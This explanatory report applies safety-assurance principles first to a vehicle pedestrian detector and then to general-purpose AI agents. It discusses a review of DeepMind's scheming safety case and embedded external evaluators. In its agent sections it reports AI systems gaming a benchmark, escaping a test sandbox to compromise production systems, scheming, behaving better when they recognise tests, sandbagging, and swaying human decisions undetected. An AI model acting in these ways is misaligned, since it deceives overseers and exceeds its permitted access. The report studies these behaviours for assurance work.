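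The last term takes little work to estimate in shadow mode or from old recordings. The old detector's boxes already mark the people, so staff only have to check the cases where the new version draws no box. Suppose the old version found everyone in 6,000 encounters, which supports a limit of one miss in 2,000, and the new version finds everyone the old one finds in another 6,000. The last term then has the same limit, so the sum is one in 1,000, twice the permitted rate.

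Comparing the versions on 60,000 encounters lowers this to about one in 1,800, which is still too high. The old evidence carries over fully only if it had some margin. If the original test had covered 7,000 encounters without a miss, the sum would be just under one in 2,000, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%. The comparison can't show that the new version finds more wheelchair users, so that claim needs new tests.

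### Approving changes in advance

A full approval for every update could delay a correction for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and it has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes.
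- A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

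A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could allow retraining with new images from the same camera. The protocol might require corrected labels, 6,000 new encounters without a miss, separate results for each group, and four weeks in shadow mode. A new camera or a higher speed would need separate approval.

The pass marks need particular care when a plan allows many updates. If each version may miss 10% more people than the previous one, the tenth update can miss 2.6 times as many as the version the approver examined. The protocol should therefore also require a comparison of every version with the one originally approved. Because the protocol protects only against failures that its tests cover, the plan should be suspended if an unexpected hazard appears, until the approver has reviewed the hazard.

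### Connecting monitoring to the safety case

Field data and updates can quickly make a written safety case outdated. In a continuous safety case, each claim stays linked to its current evidence, and a change in the evidence prompts a review of the claim.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating part of this. A machine-readable record links a safety claim to one exact file through a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The record also contains the measured value, the method and the conditions under which the result is valid. An automatic gate blocks a release if the required results are missing or too low. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends keeping versions of each component's assumptions and expected behaviour alongside the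 model and its field data.

Zhao demonstrated the gate with a prototype for a language model that looks up documents, a very different system from a vehicle. For the pedestrian detector, a gate could reliably stop a release whose test report belongs to an older model, but it couldn't detect that construction closures were missing from the hazard log.

Few published systems connect monitoring to a safety case. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that most mechanisms detect problems, document them or control releases in isolation. Exceptions include a railway project and an aviation project where monitoring can prompt new safety evidence and another evaluation. Many of the studies describe prototypes, and fewer follow a system through long-term use in production.

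The review identifies several practical obstacles. Staff may switch monitoring off if it raises too many unclear alarms. Correct answers often arrive late or never, and acting on a warning can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. In a hospital, for example, treatment may prevent the event that the software predicted. The pedestrian trial has a similar problem when a safety driver brakes early, so the team must replay the recording to see whether the detector would have found the person in time.

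Records are another weak point. One study in the review examined 85 open-source ML projects and found that developers usually logged training results and system performance but rarely logged results for subgroups. Without such records, the pedestrian team couldn't tell whether an update had made the detector worse for wheelchair users.

These findings describe published research and open-source projects, and companies may have better systems that they don't publish. Selecting the studies also involved a lot of judgement. At the full-text stage, the two reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion.

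A team with one detector can link triggers to claims without special software. Next to each trigger, it can list the claim that a breach would put in doubt, the operating limits that depend on that claim, and the person who must decide what happens next. If the miss count under street lamps reaches its trigger, the team knows that the claim for night driving no longer has enough support and that permission to drive at night depends on that claim.

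## Applying the principles to general-purpose models and agents

The pedestrian detector has one task, and its developers know which vehicle will use it. A company that trains a large language model knows much less about how it will be used, because the same model can summarise a repair manual, write software or answer a customer's complaint. In an agent, ordinary software runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, receives the result and chooses the next. Suppose the company that runs the automated vehicles gives its office staff an agent that can read internal files, run code and send email.

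### The principles in order

Principle 1 requires engineers to work out how the software could contribute to each hazard, but for a general-purpose agent that depends on what the staff ask it to do. One employee may have it translate a menu, while another has it rewrite the code that scores the detector's tests. An error in that code could put an unsafe detector on the road, yet the model's developer had no reason to list that hazard. Hawkins and Kelly expect the buyer to tell the supplier about such hazards, but a developer with millions of users can't collect every hazard, and most users have never analysed one.

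Principle 2 is harder to apply here than it was for the detector. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with examples of good answers and rewards for results that a grader rates highly. Nobody can trace a requirement such as "never change a test's pass mark" through this process to a part of the finished model. The grader can also reward the wrong thing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a simple database. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The specification didn't require the database to store users' data.

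Principle 3 is difficult to apply because there are so many possible tasks. An agent with ten tools has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of five actions, before counting the different things it could write at each step. The detector's team could estimate how many encounters happen at night, but nobody knows what the staff will ask the agent to do next year. Results also depend on the software that manages the model's tools and memory, so a test of the model without tools is weak evidence about an agent that has them. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the test setup was meant to support.

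Under Principle 4, each new tool can bring new hazardous behaviour. Giving an agent an eleventh tool adds about 61,000 possible sequences of five actions. Reading a file and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that does both can leak a customer's address. Agents can also find hazardous ways to meet a stated goal. According to Krentsel and colleagues, agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their test environment, reached the internet and compromised production systems in an attempt to cheat.

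The remaining principle, 4+1, requires confidence in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. The detector's team derived its required confidence from a tolerable accident rate, but people disagree about how much an agent contributes to risk. Some see an agent as an office tool whose mistakes somebody will notice, while others see it as software that could sabotage the company's safety work. They would require very different amounts of evidence, and no accident statistics exist to settle the disagreement.

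### When a model recognises a test

A pedestrian detector may perform better in tests than in use because dummies can be easier to detect than people. Tests of language models have a further problem, because the models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to test whether models scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. A new training method greatly reduced scheming but didn't eliminate it. The models also became better at recognising the evaluations as tests, so part of the improvement may have occurred only because they recognised that they were being tested.

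A model that recognises a test can distort the evidence in two ways. It can act more safely in a test of behaviour than it would in service. It can also deliberately do badly in a test for a dangerous ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. This makes the model look safer because failing the test suggests that it lacks the ability.

Suppose an operator runs 6,000 test tasks without a failure, which would normally support a limit of one failure in 2,000. If the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 600 are evidence about its behaviour in service:

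limit = 3 / (6,000 × (1 − 0.9)) = 1/200.

If the model recognises all the tasks as tests, the results support no limit. The operator doesn't know what share the model recognises, and the 600 unrecognised tasks may not be typical. The operator can make recognition less likely by using real past tasks in their original format, with the same tools and instructions as in service. It can also compare the results with recordings from shadow mode. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests also helps, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

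### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 that relied mainly on such tests. Its top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked these abilities.

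Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They found that nine of the 11 situational awareness tests essentially checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They also found that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

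The reviewers also questioned the first step, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone using stealth. Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code. This example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe economic harm.

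Their most important argument for anyone collecting evidence is that capability tests alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Developers also need evidence about their own processes and organisation. They identify four ways a case based on test results can fail. The last column lists suggested evidence that would help.

| Missing assurance | How a good test result can mislead | Evidence to request |
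|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | The company tests one version and deploys a later one | A record that ties each result to the exact model, tools and monitors |
| Integrity of the test system | The scoring code has a fault, or the model has altered it | An independent check of the code, and proof that the model couldn't write to it |
| Safety governance | Managers relax oversight to meet a release date | The names of people who can stop a release, and every case in which they were overruled or obeyed |
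| Culture and competence | Staff accept an arbitrary pass mark | Qualifications for safety roles, incident reports and the changes that followed |

The Military Aviation Authority also doesn't accept testing as a substitute for sound development. But a company with excellent process records can still deploy a dangerous model, so a developer needs both test and process evidence.

The review also has limits. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They saw only published material, so they could show that evidence was missing from it, but not that DeepMind had none. One reviewer, Bloomfield, helped create the method they used, so their complaints about the safety case's notation matter less than the overlap they found between the tests.

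Another gap was the required level of confidence. DeepMind gave no analysis of criticality, and the reviewers found that exposure depended on the definition of "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind alone or across Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. That definition must be settled before anyone can decide how much evidence is enough.

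### What developers now provide

OpenAI has since begun to write safety cases for training as well as deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The last two are process evidence of the kind the DeepMind case lacked. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

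OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides controls into three stages. During research, models run in closed environments without live internet access. Internal deployment adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. These stages match how hazards change, since a model that writes code for OpenAI's staff can do harm long before the public can use it.

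OpenAI can stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of a command to halt. As with a vehicle's safety monitor, the time should be measured from the first sign of danger, but this figure excludes any delay before the command. The total time also has to be short compared with the speed of the harm. Knight Capital's software sent more than four million trading orders in 45 minutes, or about 50,000 every 35 seconds. A model in a closed environment can do much less in that time, so evidence that the stop is fast enough depends on evidence that the environment is closed.

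OpenAI also publishes a governance framework that it says draws on ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The framework describes what OpenAI intends to do. To check whether OpenAI follows it, an assessor would need records of actual reviews, including some in which reviewers refused or delayed a model.

### Outside assessors and their independence

Such records are confidential, so an assessor has to work inside the company to see them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for risks that arise during internal use. These tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every deployment or how its staff respond to a warning.

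In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR would have employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe each organisation's terms.

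| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

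Independence, one of the factors that make evidence trustworthy, depends on money, staff, access and publication. The financial terms are good. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts none for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing credit. Staff selection is less independent, because OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Approval is a reasonable security check, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic.

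Limited access is the main weakness at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed that pilot too. Apollo's team may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but considers the promise unmet.

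The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's full report, but the public will see only the results on released models. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model and none in the released ones, its public report could show no serious problems. The public therefore can't treat a clean report as evidence about internal use, where several of the risks in the DeepMind review begin.

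Some of the terms reduce this problem. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions, so readers will know about the resulting assurance deficit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. If the company and the assessor published the list of claims before the work began, the assessor could mark each one as supported, refuted or impossible to assess. Readers would then notice if a redaction removed a verdict, although it could still hide the reasons for one.

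### An agent that drafts maintenance orders

An organisation that buys access to a model can't wait for all this evidence, but it can limit what it uses the model for. For example, the vehicle operator could remove the office agent's email and code tools and have it only read a fault report and the repair manual, then fill in a maintenance order. A technician would approve or reject every order before the workshop sees it.

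Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, call such a boundary an operational envelope. It specifies the actions the agent may take, its subject area, rules that must always hold, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. At the lowest of their four levels, a person has to approve every action. With the envelope fixed, the operator can collect evidence under each principle:

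| Principle | Evidence for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | A hazard log. For example, an order for a new windscreen omits recalibration of the camera behind it, and the detector then puts people in the wrong place |
| 2 | A list of compulsory steps for each repair, with links to the agent's instructions, the order form and the tests |
| 3 | Orders drafted from 3,000 past fault reports with no compulsory step missing, which supports a limit of one omission in 1,000 |
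| 4 | Tests with misleading reports, and conventional software that rejects unknown part numbers and missing steps |
| 4+1 | An estimate of how often a dangerous order would reach the workshop, and trials of the technicians |

Suppose 500 orders a year need a safety-critical step. If the agent omits the step at the limit of one order in 1,000, it does so once every two years. If technicians overlook one omission in five, a faulty order gets through about once every ten years. If they approve almost everything and overlook four in five, one gets through every two and a half years.

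The operator therefore needs evidence about the technicians as well as the model. It can plant faulty drafts among the real ones and have software remove any that a technician approves. To show with 95% confidence that a technician overlooks at most one in five faults, the technician has to catch all 14 in a planted set. Each technician needs a separate set, because a shared one could hide a person who approves everything. Technicians should also read the original fault report, because if they see only the agent's summary, they will repeat any misreading in it. Barrett and colleagues report that in DeepMind's own tests, models that tried to sway people's decisions succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

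The conventional check adds more protection than the technicians do. If it blocks 90% of omissions and technicians catch 80% of the rest, a faulty order gets through about once in 100 years. However, the omissions that the check misses will mostly involve steps that nobody put on the list, and technicians may not think of those either.

A trial at a Vietnamese bank shows why the whole agent needs testing. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this error. Tuan and Sanyal also generated tests automatically from formal descriptions of the regulations. These tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built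 around imaginary users, so people still have to write tests for many of the rules.

The operator needs either a fixed version of the model or notice of each change and time to repeat the tests. The operator should also watch for the agent's job gradually expanding. If technicians start approving orders in ten seconds, or a manager lets the agent order parts by itself, the agent is no longer being used as approved.

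### Is a bounded use enough?

Many safety engineers would say that the principles apply to a general-purpose model as they do to any other component, as long as someone defines its use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Department of Defense staff, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". The maintenance agent supports this view, because its hazards fit in one log and the operator can test it on the work it will do.

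Whether an operator can rely on the boundary around an agent's job depends on what enforces it. An instruction to stay within the job is only another input to the model, which may not follow it. If the agent has no email tool and conventional software checks every order, the operator can rely on the boundary even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

The opposing view is that general-purpose systems need a different basis, because a boundary removes the generality that makes them useful. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that written requirements match what people want, or that a test environment matches the real world, when both keep changing. They recommend continually revising the requirements as evidence arrives from deployment and keeping people in charge of important decisions. The argument is sound, but it also applies to the Warsaw landing logic, so the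 problem is an old one that general-purpose systems have to a greater degree.

The more serious objection is that the developer, unlike its customers, can't limit what the model is used for. A developer's staff may use a model to write the monitoring software for its successor, so a fault in one model can weaken the evidence about the next. Customers also share the model. If 1,000 operators each accept one faulty order every 100 years, there will be about ten a year across all of them, and a bad update could cause many faulty orders in the same week. No operator would see this combined risk in its own safety case.

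On present evidence, the bounded approach is the better choice for an organisation that deploys an agent. A developer can still use the principles to identify what is missing, as the DeepMind review did with hazard logs and criticality levels from conventional engineering. But the principles were written for software in a known system and have no separate category for evidence about the organisation or about total harm across all users. The main alternative so far is to claim that the model is incapable of severe harm. That claim depends on tests, which the model may recognise as tests, and it becomes harder to defend as developers make models more capable. Until developers have better evidence, they can apply the principles to each internal use separately, starting with those where a model can change its own tests or monitors.
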